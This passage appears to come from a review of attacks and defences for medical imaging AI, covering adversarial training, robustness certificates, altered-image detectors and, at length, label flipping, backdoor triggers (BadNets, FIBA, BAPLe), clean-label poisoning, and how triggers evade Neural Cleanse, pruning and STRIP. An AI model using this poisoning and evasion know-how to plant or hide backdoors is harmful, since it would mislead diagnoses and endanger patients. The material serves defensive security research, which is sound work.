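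Larger networks gained more from adversarial training. On the four-class retinal task, the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet, a large network, was 57.9% accurate on unaltered images and 41.5% accurate under attack, compared with 44.9% and 24.2% for the much smaller MobileNetV2. Ma and colleagues had attributed the vulnerability of medical models mainly to networks too large for their task. These results don't test that explanation directly, because the accuracy of every ordinarily trained network fell to zero under attack, but they suggest that using a smaller network is a poor defence.

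Segmentation models lost much less accuracy on unaltered images when trained to resist attacks. After adversarial training, the Dice score for skin lesions fell from 0.883 to 0.867 on unaltered images, but rose from 0.140 to 0.694 under a PGD attack at eight grey levels. For lungs on chest X-rays, it fell from 0.988 to 0.981 on unaltered images and rose from 0.246 to 0.860 under attack. One possible reason is that every pixel in a segmentation dataset has a label, so the model learns more from each image.

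Dong and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to images from new hospitals. They took a model that links X-rays to text, trained it adversarially on one collection and attacked it on three others. They conclude that its robustness generalises effectively. Under attack, the best version had an AUROC of 0.694 on one collection and 0.541 on another. On the third, which covers 192 diseases, many of them rare, its AUROC was 0.505, which is no better than guessing.

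### Are vision transformers safer?

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, such as ResNet, which analyse an image by building up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet with a vision transformer. They trained both on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, and tested them on slides from 249 patients in another collection. The table gives their AUROC under PGD.

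| Model | Training | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

With ordinary training, the transformer was far more robust than ResNet. Its gradients were smaller, so the same change to a pixel moved its score less. Its internal features also kept the cancer types further apart, both before and during an attack. Having more parameters and more pretraining images did not alone explain the transformer's robustness, since a larger convolutional network with more pretraining was even easier to attack than ResNet.

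Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues conclude that pathology should adopt transformers because they are inherently protected. Their table instead supports choosing the adversarially trained ResNet, which had a higher AUROC than either transformer under all three attacks and lost only 0.006 on unaltered images. Their abstract describes transformers as "orders of magnitude more robust", but the gap in the main comparison of attack success rates was less than tenfold. For example, AutoAttack at the largest of the three budgets succeeded on 48.7% of images with ResNet and 13.3% with the transformer.

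The budgets are a bigger problem. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget in the table, 0.0015, is 0.4 of a grey level, which an ordinary 8-bit file cannot store. The researchers also tried ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, and the attacks then succeeded on 52% to 64% of images with every ordinarily trained model. In their blinded test, observers began to notice the noise only at 0.13 for the transformer and 0.19 for ResNet, although the researchers consider attacks at 0.1 less relevant because people might see them. An attacker could therefore use more than sixty times the largest budget in the table, and at that strength the transformer's advantage had almost disappeared. The results do not show where between 0.0015 and 0.1 it was lost.

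There is other evidence against relying on the architecture. Most of the pathology foundation models that failed under a single faint pattern, at 20 grey levels, were vision transformers. According to *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, attackers can exploit the way a transformer combines information from distant parts of an image.

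The pathology study also shows that adversarial training can protect against only a narrow range of attacks. Models trained against PGD resisted several other attacks that add small amounts of noise. AdvDrop instead removes detail from the image, and adversarial training raised the success rate of AdvDrop's strongest setting from 56% to 76% with ResNet and from 45% to 64% with the transformer.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

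Suppose the only sign of a disease is a haze five grey levels brighter than healthy tissue. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight levels can erase the haze from a diseased patient's image or add it to a healthy patient's. A model trained against that attacker has to learn to ignore the haze, and will then miss the disease in unaltered images too.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, describe the same effect mathematically. For a small budget, the loss on an attacked image is roughly the ordinary loss plus terms for how steeply the loss rises and how sharply it curves. If the budget limits each pixel separately, keeping only the slope gives

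$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

The sum runs over all the pixels $x_j$, so adversarial training acts like ordinary training with a penalty for depending on many pixels at once. A larger ε makes the penalty heavier. The same sum made the linear classifier fragile. Reducing it removes that weakness but also suppresses faint patterns that help to separate one disease from another.

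Han and colleagues (not the group that attacked heart tracings) tested adversarial training on knee MRI, lung CT and 191,027 chest X-rays. It clearly reduced AUROC on the two smaller datasets, and reduced it less on the X-rays. More data did not fully solve the problem. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the adversarially trained model did about as well when trained on a tenth of the X-rays as on all of them.

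Han and colleagues' remedy is dual batch normalisation. Many networks contain layers that rescale internal features according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones, so a network that handles both has to use a compromise between them. Han and colleagues gave the network separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, and kept all the other parameters the same for both. The model then no longer differed in AUROC from an ordinary model on any of the three datasets. On 22,433 X-rays from a different collection, it performed about as well as the ordinary model overall, but slightly worse on some findings.

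A hospital would have to choose one set of layers for each incoming image without knowing whether someone had altered it. When Han and colleagues switched between the two sets, the shape of the loss around an image changed greatly. A model that is accurate when it uses the clean layers is therefore not necessarily robust when it uses them. In the kidney cancer experiment, dual normalisation protected the model well, but no better than plain adversarial training, and its AUROC on unaltered images was 0.946, compared with 0.954 for adversarial training.

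Adversarial training also produced more useful maps of the pixels that most affected a model's loss. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with dual normalisation. On knee MRI, the corresponding averages were 0.49, 0.74 and 2.17. Even the best maps scored only around the middle of the scale.

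The studies that disagree about how much robustness reduces accuracy trained against attacks of very different strengths. Assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1, the training budget was eight grey levels for most of the benchmark, about 1.3 for the chest X-ray model in the study by Han and colleagues, and 0.4 for the kidney cancer models. The smallest budget should also reduce accuracy the least. On the benchmark's chest X-rays, halving the training budget to four levels raised AUROC on unaltered films to 0.736, above the ordinary model's 0.710. Dong and colleagues suggest that chest films look so alike that slightly altered copies serve as useful extra examples. However, the smaller budget gave less protection, with an AUROC under attack of 0.304, compared with 0.355 for the eight-level budget.

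The amount of data also matters, as the 960 retinal photographs show, and so does the difficulty of the task. Finding a cylinder in a plastic block probably doesn't depend on faint signs that adversarial training would teach a model to ignore. Results are also hard to compare because some studies report accuracy and others AUROC. Adversarial training could shift all of a model's scores to one side of the threshold, which would reduce accuracy without changing how well the model ranks patients. A developer therefore has to measure the loss of performance on the intended images, at a perturbation budget chosen in advance, rather than rely on a published figure.

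### Certificates

Testing a model against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular image. The usual way to obtain one for a large network is randomised smoothing. The software adds different random noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer.

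The noise at each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the next most common has probability $p_B$, the answer cannot change unless the perturbation is longer than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Length here means the L2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

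The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image. Suppose the model classifies 90% of them as "healthy". In the worst case, the boundary with "diseased" is flat and lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the centre. An attacker must shift the image at least that far before half the copies cross the boundary and the majority changes.

With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. Changing all of them by one grey level gives a perturbation of length

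$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 1.52$$

Changing every value in the image by one grey level, the smallest change an 8-bit file can store, produces a perturbation almost five times the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of one grey level in about 6,700 of the values, or a change of a fifth of a level in all of them.

With the same noise, the certificate could be extended to 1.52 only if the model gave the same answer on all but about one in two billion noisy copies, which nobody could check for each patient. More noise would also enlarge the radius, but σ = 0.25 is already 64 grey levels, enough to hide a faint nodule. A perturbation outside the radius may still fail, but the proof does not cover it. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right, because a model can give the same wrong answer consistently.

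Dong and colleagues describe a related medical method called MedRDF, which needs no retraining. It makes noisy copies of an image, removes the noise with a separate program, takes a majority vote of the model's predictions and gives the doctor a confidence score. Other methods compress or clean the image once before the model reads it. Dong and colleagues warn that this is riskier in medicine than with everyday photographs, because the diagnosis may depend on only a few pixels, which the cleaning could remove.

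### The worst change and the typical change

Adversarial training and certificates both concern the worst change within a limit. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that doctors should care more about how often a model fails when something ordinary goes wrong. They define probabilistic robustness as

$$R(x,\gamma) = \Pr\big(f_\theta(x+\delta) = y\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \gamma$$

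where δ is now a random perturbation of size at most γ, and the result is the probability that the model still gives the correct label $y$. A model can score well on this measure and still fail in the worst case, like the linear classifier that random noise hardly affected.

Zhang and colleagues tested how disturbances such as poor focus and changes in brightness affect two networks that sort small images of bowel tissue into nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly, but only 66.0% of images with poor focus and 40.2% of those with motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but about the same with motion blur, at 40.7%. These errors arose without an attacker, and a worn or badly adjusted scanner could cause the same ones.

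This is the more useful measurement for everyday safety, particularly since no attack on a clinical model has been confirmed. Worst-case tests are still needed where someone has a reason to cheat, because that person will not choose a change at random. The experiment also follows the definition only loosely, since motion blur can change individual pixels by a large amount. The results therefore don't describe small perturbations, and they depend on how severe the researchers made each disturbance. They come from one dataset and two networks of the same family.

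### Detecting altered images

Software can try to detect an altered image and withhold the result, rather than try to classify the image correctly. Ma and colleagues found this surprisingly easy for the medical images they had attacked. They examined the features that the network's layers compute before the final answer.

One of their detectors uses kernel density, which measures whether an image's features lie among those of normal training images with the same predicted label:

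$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of training images with label $k$, $z(x)$ is the list of features, and σ sets how near another image must be to count. A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance 3σ contributes about 0.0001. A low total means the image has few close neighbours, which makes it suspicious.

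Another detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how the distances to an image's nearest neighbours are spread out:

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $r_n$ is the largest of the $n$ distances. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4, while three at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they would be for a point that lies apart from the normal data. Ma and colleagues calculated this value at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results.

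A third detector was a classifier trained directly on features from the network's second-to-last layer. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating altered images from normal ones.

| Detector | Retina: FGSM, PGD | Chest X-ray: FGSM, PGD | Skin: FGSM, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.95 | 0.65, 0.93 |
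| Features themselves | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.99 |

On everyday photographs, by contrast, detectors of this kind often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple features that the network learns from medical images. In a normal image, these features are active in only a small region. An ordinary attack is designed only to increase the loss, not to keep the features looking normal. PGD also keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed, which can push the features even further from their usual values. Maps of the network's attention showed it moving from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, whereas on a photograph of a cat it moved only from the ear to the face.

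The detectors also seemed to work on attacks they had not been trained on. After training on FGSM alone, a detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 against each of the other attacks on all three datasets. But Ma and colleagues trained and tested on the same underlying images in this experiment, so the normal images in the test set had also been used in training. The main results don't have this problem, although the skin test set contained only 107 images before alteration.

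These tests used only standard attacks, which were not designed to evade the detectors. Dong and colleagues report that researchers later developed adaptive attacks that evade such detectors. The high AUROCs therefore measure how well the detectors catch attackers who don't know about them or don't try to get past them.

### A claim to resist adaptive attacks

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector that requires no training. The detector adds weak random noise to an image and runs the model again. The noise should hardly affect the score of a genuine image, but it may disrupt an adversarial pattern and let the score move back towards the right answer. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and flags the image if the score has moved by more than two standard deviations of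 the shifts seen in clean images.

The tests covered three networks and four attacks (FGSM, PGD and two similar methods) on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Its lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2.

Several choices made the detector's task easier. The researchers stopped each attack as soon as the predicted class changed, which an attacker would have no reason to do. Many altered images were therefore probably only just on the wrong side of the threshold, where a little noise could push them back. They also excluded failed attacks and images that the model had misclassified before any attack. In a separate test on chest X-rays that included failed attacks, the detection rate was 86.1%. It rose to 98.0% only when they restricted the test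 to the 429 of 624 images on which the model had been most confident and correct.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe the method as state of the art partly because of "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they didn't run one. They argue that an attack that survives random noise would be difficult to make. The earlier heart-tracing experiments give reason to doubt this, because one altered tracing still fooled the network in all 1,000 noisy versions. Those experiments used a different kind of data and a different network, so they don't prove that this detector would fail, but they do show that not every adversarial example is sensitive to noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also expect the method to work less well against patches, which they think people would notice on a radiological image.

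The claim that a detector resists adaptive attacks is a prediction until it has been properly tested. In a convincing test, the attacker would know how the detector works, including its threshold. An attack would count as successful only if the model gave the wrong diagnosis and the detector failed to flag the image. The researchers would report how often this happened at a fixed rate of false alarms, and publish the code so that others could try stronger attacks.

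### False alarms

Even a detector that performs as well in a hospital as in the laboratory would have the same problem with rare attacks as radiologists looking for forged scans. Suppose that 10 images in a million have been altered, and that a detector catches 99% of altered images and correctly passes 98% of genuine ones. It would catch 9.9 of the altered images, or about 10, and wrongly flag

$$999{,}990 \times 0.02 \approx 20{,}000$$

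genuine ones. Only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. If a member of staff took two minutes to check each alarm, the work would take more than 650 hours, and someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too. At the 3.0% false alarm rate of the noise-based detector, there would be 30,000 false alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine image in 100,000. None of the medical studies here tested enough images to measure such a low rate. Ma and colleagues, for example, had a test set of 2,129 retinal images. An AUROC close to 1 doesn't establish that a detector achieves this rate either, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and a hospital has to choose one.

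Attacks would be more common in some settings, such as claims from a clinic already under investigation for fraud. If one image in 100 were altered, the same detector would catch 99 of the 100 altered images in a set of 10,000 and raise 198 false alarms, so one alarm in three would be real. An investigator could follow up these alarms. In routine screening, the alarm would have to trigger an automatic check, such as comparing the file the model received with the original in the archive. But if it were practical to check 20,000 flagged images this way, it might be practical to check all of them, and the hospital would then have little need for the detector.

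## Poisoned training data in diagnostic models

Poisoned training data can affect every patient a hospital uses the model on. An attacker can use wrong labels to make the model worse overall, corrupt the data for one disease or one group of patients, or plant a backdoor.

### Wrong labels

The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes "pneumonia" to "healthy" on some images and "healthy" to "pneumonia" on others. Suppose the attacker flips a random share $q$ of all labels. For a patient whose true probability of disease is $p$, a model that fits the flipped labels perfectly gives the score

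$$p' = p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

If a patient's score is 0.9, randomly flipping 10% of the training labels lowers it to 0.82, and flipping 30% lowers it to 0.66. Both are still above a threshold of 0.5, so the diagnosis stays the same. At 50%, every patient scores 0.5 and the labels contain no information. Random flipping therefore has to affect a large share of the labels before it changes many diagnoses.

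*SoK* (2024), a review of security in healthcare AI, tested untargeted poisoning on six kinds of model that predict disease risk from MIMIC-III patient records. With 10% of the data poisoned, a decision tree's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.6%, while the other five models lost at most 2.3 percentage points. The decision tree probably lost more because a single tree can keep dividing patients into smaller groups until it memorises individual wrong labels. With 50% poisoned, all six models did worse than random guessing, although the review considers such a high share impractical.

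One of these models, a support vector machine, fell from 88.5% to 11.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which would happen if the model had switched from giving every patient the common answer to giving every patient the rare one. In that case, it had little diagnostic skill even before the poisoning.

The damage also depends on the data. In *Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (2020), a paper on patient monitoring, altering 30% of the training data reduced accuracy by 28.21% for logistic regression and 2.15% for a random forest. In the MIMIC-III experiment, poisoning the same share of the data reduced logistic regression's accuracy by only 4.8 points.

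### One disease or one group of patients

An attacker does far more damage per label by changing labels in only one direction. If the attacker relabels a share $q$ of the diseased patients as healthy and leaves the healthy patients' labels alone, a score of $p$ falls to $p(1-q)$. Relabelling half the diseased patients lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.45, which is below the threshold. If one patient in ten has the disease, this requires changing only 5% of all labels. Flipping 5% of labels at random would lower the same score only to 0.86.

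AUROC would not reveal this attack, because halving every score leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Accuracy might not reveal it either, because developers often split one collection into training and test images. If the attacker changed labels before the split, the test labels contain the same errors.

Medical researchers were studying targeted poisoning before most of the work on adversarial images was done. In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues generated false examples to add to a training set. Their method could push a model towards a chosen class or cause arbitrary errors. They tested it with six learning algorithms on five healthcare datasets. It could work when the attacker had only summary statistics of the training data, and sometimes with no access to the data, though less effectively.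 According to *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020), one aim was to prevent the diagnosis of an underactive thyroid.

Models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, have no threshold to absorb small errors. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) includes a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding if the dose is too high. Poisoned data changed the predicted dose for half the patients by an average of 139%, and for a tenth of those patients by 359%. This attack required detailed information about the model. A simpler attack needed very little information and still worked reasonably well, though it was less powerful.

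Harm to a small group is hard to see in an overall result. If a test set of 10,000 patients includes 40 people from one ethnic group who have the disease, and poisoning makes the model miss 20 of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Reporting results separately for each group would expose the harm but not its cause, because such errors can resemble existing inequalities in health care, as Abtahi and colleagues point out.

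### How a backdoor works

A backdoor attack on an X-ray model might proceed as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small white square, and a target label, such as "healthy".
2. The attacker adds the square to some of the training images and labels them all "healthy".
3. The developer trains the model as usual. In the training data, the square always goes with "healthy", and it is easier to recognise than the signs of disease, so the model learns to rely on it.
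4. The developer tests the model on images without the square. The model performs normally, and the hospital installs it.
5. The attacker adds the square to a diseased patient's X-ray, and the model calls it healthy.

Training on the mixed data minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,t\big)$$

where $D_c$ contains the clean images, $D_p$ the images chosen for poisoning, $B$ adds the trigger and $t$ is the target label. The two sums hardly conflict, because the trigger shows the model which of them an image belongs to. This is why accuracy on ordinary test images can stay almost the same.

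BadNets, one of the first backdoor attacks, used patterns of pixels as triggers. Later researchers fooled face recognition with real objects such as glasses, according to *Natural Occlusion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, a paper on pedestrian detectors. An attacker therefore does not always need to edit a file to activate a backdoor.

Researchers have to report both clean accuracy, measured on images without the trigger, and the attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A model that labels every image "healthy" has a 100% success rate for that target but is useless for diagnosis. Even excellent clean accuracy does not show whether a model has a backdoor or how often the backdoor works. Researchers should exclude images that already belong to the target class from the success rate, and use a control to measure how often a model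 without the backdoor gives the target label.

### Experiments on medical images

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. Their trigger was a black square of one to 16 pixels. Matsuo and Takemoto (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Deep Neural Network-Based System for COVID-19 Detection*, attacked COVID-Net, an open-source model that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They fine-tuned it on 6,978 images, 698 of which had a pale 5 × 5 pixel square near one corner.

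Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, used a trigger that has no particular location. Any image can be described as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The outlines of objects depend mostly on phase. Feng and colleagues left the phase alone and blended the amplitudes of the longest waves with those of an everyday photograph:

$$A' = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{scan}} + \alpha A_{\text{photo}}$$

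With α at 0.15 to 0.20, the method slightly changes the shading of the scan but keeps its anatomy in place. It was tested on classifying skin lesions, outlining kidney tumours on CT, and finding artefacts in endoscopy video.

Newer work concerns foundation models that compare an image with written descriptions and choose the closest description. A developer can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a short list of numbers placed before each class name. In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in these prompts. Their trigger combined a 24 × 24 pixel patch with faint noise of up to eight grey levels. They optimised the noise together with the prompt. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack and tested a repair. The last two rows of the table show their results.

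| Task | Share poisoned | Without trigger: clean model → poisoned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 14 diseases (3 × 3 pixel trigger) | 40% | AUROC 0.846 → 0.851 | 99.8% |
| COVID-Net, target "normal" | 10% | 94.3% → 88.7% | 99.3% |
| COVID-Net, target "pneumonia" | 10% | 94.3% → 78.7% | 99.3% |
| Skin lesions | 10% | 86.2% → 85.4% | 99.5% |
| Kidney tumours on CT | 30% | Overlap 0.56 → 0.55 | 71.4% of tumour pixels |
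| Endoscopy artefacts | 20% | Precision 19.4 → 19.5 | 16.6% of artefacts |
| Bowel tissue, foundation model PLIP | 5% | 90.8% → 87.8% | 98.2% |
| Chest X-ray, foundation model MedCLIP | 5% | 58.5% → 47.2% | 99.1% |

Backdoors in classifiers nearly always worked, but some also lowered accuracy on clean images. Matsuo and Takemoto's model with the target "pneumonia" was 15.6 points less accurate than the original, though they call the loss slight. A hospital that knew the original's accuracy would notice this drop, even with a test set of only 150 images. MedCLIP also lost 11.3 points on one dataset.

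The chest X-ray figures from Nwadike and colleagues are the best values reached at any point in training. They conclude that even a single-pixel trigger can achieve a success rate of 100%. But the model's highest AUROC for the true diseases was 0.824 both with and without that pixel, so at some point in training the pixel had almost no effect. The lowest success rates rose sharply only when the trigger reached 3 × 3 pixels. An attacker who only supplies data can't choose when training stops, so the larger trigger is more realistic. The control without a trigger reached a "success" rate of 57% at a threshold of 0.6, though its results varied widely between runs.

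An insider who adds only a few files could not reach most of the shares in the table. Feng and colleagues altered more images than the table shows. Other photographs also activated their backdoor in 83% of cases at first. They reduced this to 7% by blending other photographs into a second, equal share of the training images and keeping the correct labels on those images. This doubled the altered share to 20% for skin lesions and 60% for kidney tumours.

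Hanif and colleagues needed far fewer images. Poisoning eight out of 288, which they call 5% but is 2.8%, gave a success rate above 90% on bowel tissue. However, their attacker trains the prompt and designs the trigger to suit it, as a dishonest company might if a hospital paid it to adapt a model. An insider who could only add images would not have this advantage. When Hanif and colleagues used the *FIBA* trigger in prompt learning on the same tissue images, its success rate was only 17.4% with a model called QuiltNet. The images cover nine tissue types, so a trigger that did nothing would score about 11% if the count included images already in the target class.

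A backdoored prompt can also work on a model it wasn't made for. When prompts and triggers made for MedCLIP were used on BioMedCLIP, attack success fell by less than 10 points, but transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Transfer between the two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, depended on the dataset. In one case the backdoor transferred almost perfectly but clean accuracy fell substantially, which might stop a hospital from using the prompt.

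Models that outline organs and tumours seem harder to backdoor than classifiers, judging by the kidney results, but newer methods may change this. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which was not specifically about medical images, a backdoor could change the outline of one chosen object while mostly sparing its surroundings, and it stayed reliable when only a small share of the training samples contained the trigger. A medical version might leave one tumour unmarked and outline everything else correctly. *StealthMark* (2026) uses a harmless backdoor to prove who owns a medical segmentation model, so finding a backdoor does not prove that someone meant to hurt patients.

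Models trained on patient records have the same weakness. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) reports that triggers could cause both false alarms and missed cases, and that they worked more often when the attacker poisoned more records or used a stronger trigger.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

A radiologist checking the training data would notice an obvious pneumonia labelled "healthy". In clean-label poisoning, every label looks right, and the attacker changes only the images.

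To plant a backdoor this way, the attacker adds the trigger to images that really are healthy. This alone has little effect, because the model can recognise those images from the anatomy. So the attacker also adds a faint perturbation that makes the anatomy less useful for training, which makes the model rely more on the trigger.

Another version has no trigger and targets one particular scan. The attacker starts with a healthy image $b$ and looks for an altered image $x$ that solves

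$$\min_x\; \|z(x)-z(s)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

where $s$ is the diseased scan that the attacker wants the model to misread and $z$ gives the network's internal features. The first term makes the network process $x$ much as it processes the diseased scan, while the second keeps $x$ looking like the healthy image. A reviewer correctly labels $x$ "healthy", and training then moves the diseased scan towards the same label.

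The imaging experiments in the table all used wrong labels, so they do not show how well clean-label poisoning works on medical images. An attacker could also use a cruder form of clean-label poisoning that needs no calculation, by selecting borderline X-rays and giving them all the same defensible label.

### Planted triggers and accidental shortcuts

A model can learn a misleading association without an attacker. Suppose one hospital places a distinctive metal letter in the corner of its X-rays, and 60% of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 10% elsewhere. The model can reduce its loss by raising the pneumonia score whenever the letter appears. This is called a shortcut, and the model learns it the same way it learns a backdoor.

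Shortcuts and backdoors behave differently in testing. In other films from the same hospitals, the letter still predicts pneumonia, so the shortcut makes the model look better than it is. Films from a new hospital lack the letter, so a fall in accuracy there can expose the shortcut. A backdoor passes both tests because neither set of films contains the trigger, so validation at several hospitals is a poor test for backdoors, although it is good practice for other reasons.

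Anyone who suspects a particular mark can add it to some images, remove it from others and compare the model's scores. This would reveal either problem, but a hospital can't test every possible mark. Hanif and colleagues designed their trigger patch to resemble the markers often found on medical images, so a radiologist who saw it would have little reason to report it.

### Checking the training data

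Label auditing means having experts recheck a sample of the training images. It works only if the experts can see the problem and the sample includes some poisoned images. At the 10% share used for COVID-Net, a random sample of 30 images would have a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Abtahi and colleagues imagine 250 doctored images in a million, where a 95% chance would require a sample of about 12,000. They also argue that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share, which would make audits of large collections even less reliable. An audit would probably have exposed most of the attacks in the table, but it would miss clean-label poisoning.

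Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed monitoring several measures of accuracy for unexpected changes. This suits a model that a hospital retrains regularly, because a sudden fall suggests a problem with the newest data. The method only works if the poisoning reduces measured accuracy, and a well-designed backdoor does not reduce it.

For each label, activation clustering takes the network's internal features for all the training images with that label and divides them into two groups. Genuine healthy images should resemble each other, whereas poisoned ones are labelled healthy only because of the trigger and may form a separate, smaller group. The defender needs the original training data, and the poisoned images must be a minority of their class. At the 40% share used by Nwadike and colleagues, they could easily be the majority. Nwadike and colleagues add that attackers can avoid such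 methods with a slightly different trigger, and that existing defences assumed one label per image, while a chest X-ray can show several diseases.

Khan and colleagues describe activation clustering as largely unexplored for medical foundation models. When they plotted the features of images with the trigger, the images did not collapse into one group. This is only a visual check, but the result makes sense because prompt learning never changes the part of the network that processes images, so training cannot move the poisoned images' features closer together.

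### Checking the finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually has no access to its training data. Neural Cleanse, a method for reconstructing triggers, needs only the model and some clean images. For each label $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every image:

$$\min_{m,\,r}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x\,(1-m)+r\,m),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

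The mask $m$ sets where the patch goes, and $r$ gives its contents. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, that label is probably the target of a backdoor. The software measures this difference in size with an anomaly index, and a value above 2 counts as suspicious.

Feng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which flags a model as backdoored when its anomaly index exceeds 2, on their skin-lesion models, which have eight labels. The index was 0.83 for a clean model and 2.56 for a model with a white-square trigger, the kind of trigger the method was designed to find. It was only 1.26 for *FIBA* and below 2 for two other triggers that spread over the whole image.

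Neural Cleanse's index also cannot single out a backdoored label when a model gives yes-or-no diagnoses. The index divides the distance between a label's patch size and the median patch size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. With only two labels, both patch sizes are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the patches is. A hospital would need another way to judge the patch, such as comparing it with patches for models it trusts.

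Pruning removes the units of a network that respond weakly to clean images, assuming that a backdoor uses units that are otherwise idle. On skin lesion images, removing 40% of the units in one layer cut the success rate of the white-square trigger to below 10%. *FIBA* still succeeded more than 90% of the time after Feng and colleagues removed 80%. Its trigger changes the shading of the whole image, so it may use the same units as ordinary diagnosis.

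A defender can also look for triggers in incoming images. STRIP overlays each image with others and flags it if the model's prediction stays the same. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it detected the visible triggers but missed *FIBA*. Nwadike and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, which maps the areas of an image that most influence the prediction. In their example, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the trigger in the middle of the chest. They did not test triggers placed where a doctor would expect to see disease. With *FIBA*, the maps looked much like those of a clean model. Matsuo and Takemoto also warn that an attacker can train a model to produce misleading maps.

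### Retraining on trusted data

Further training on trusted images could remove a model's backdoor if the hospital has enough of these images and if training without the trigger weakens the model's response to it. Matsuo and Takemoto tested this by fine-tuning their backdoored COVID-Net models on 6,980 clean images. Clean accuracy recovered to between 90.7% and 96.0%, but the targeted backdoors still had success rates of 60.0% to 80.7%.

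Those rates overstate how much of the backdoor survived, because a third of the test images already belonged to the target class. If the models still labelled all of those correctly, the trigger changed the answer on about 40% to 71% of the others. That is still far too many for a hospital to rely on ordinary fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. The untargeted backdoor, which could cause any wrong answer, mostly disappeared, with a success rate of about 10%.

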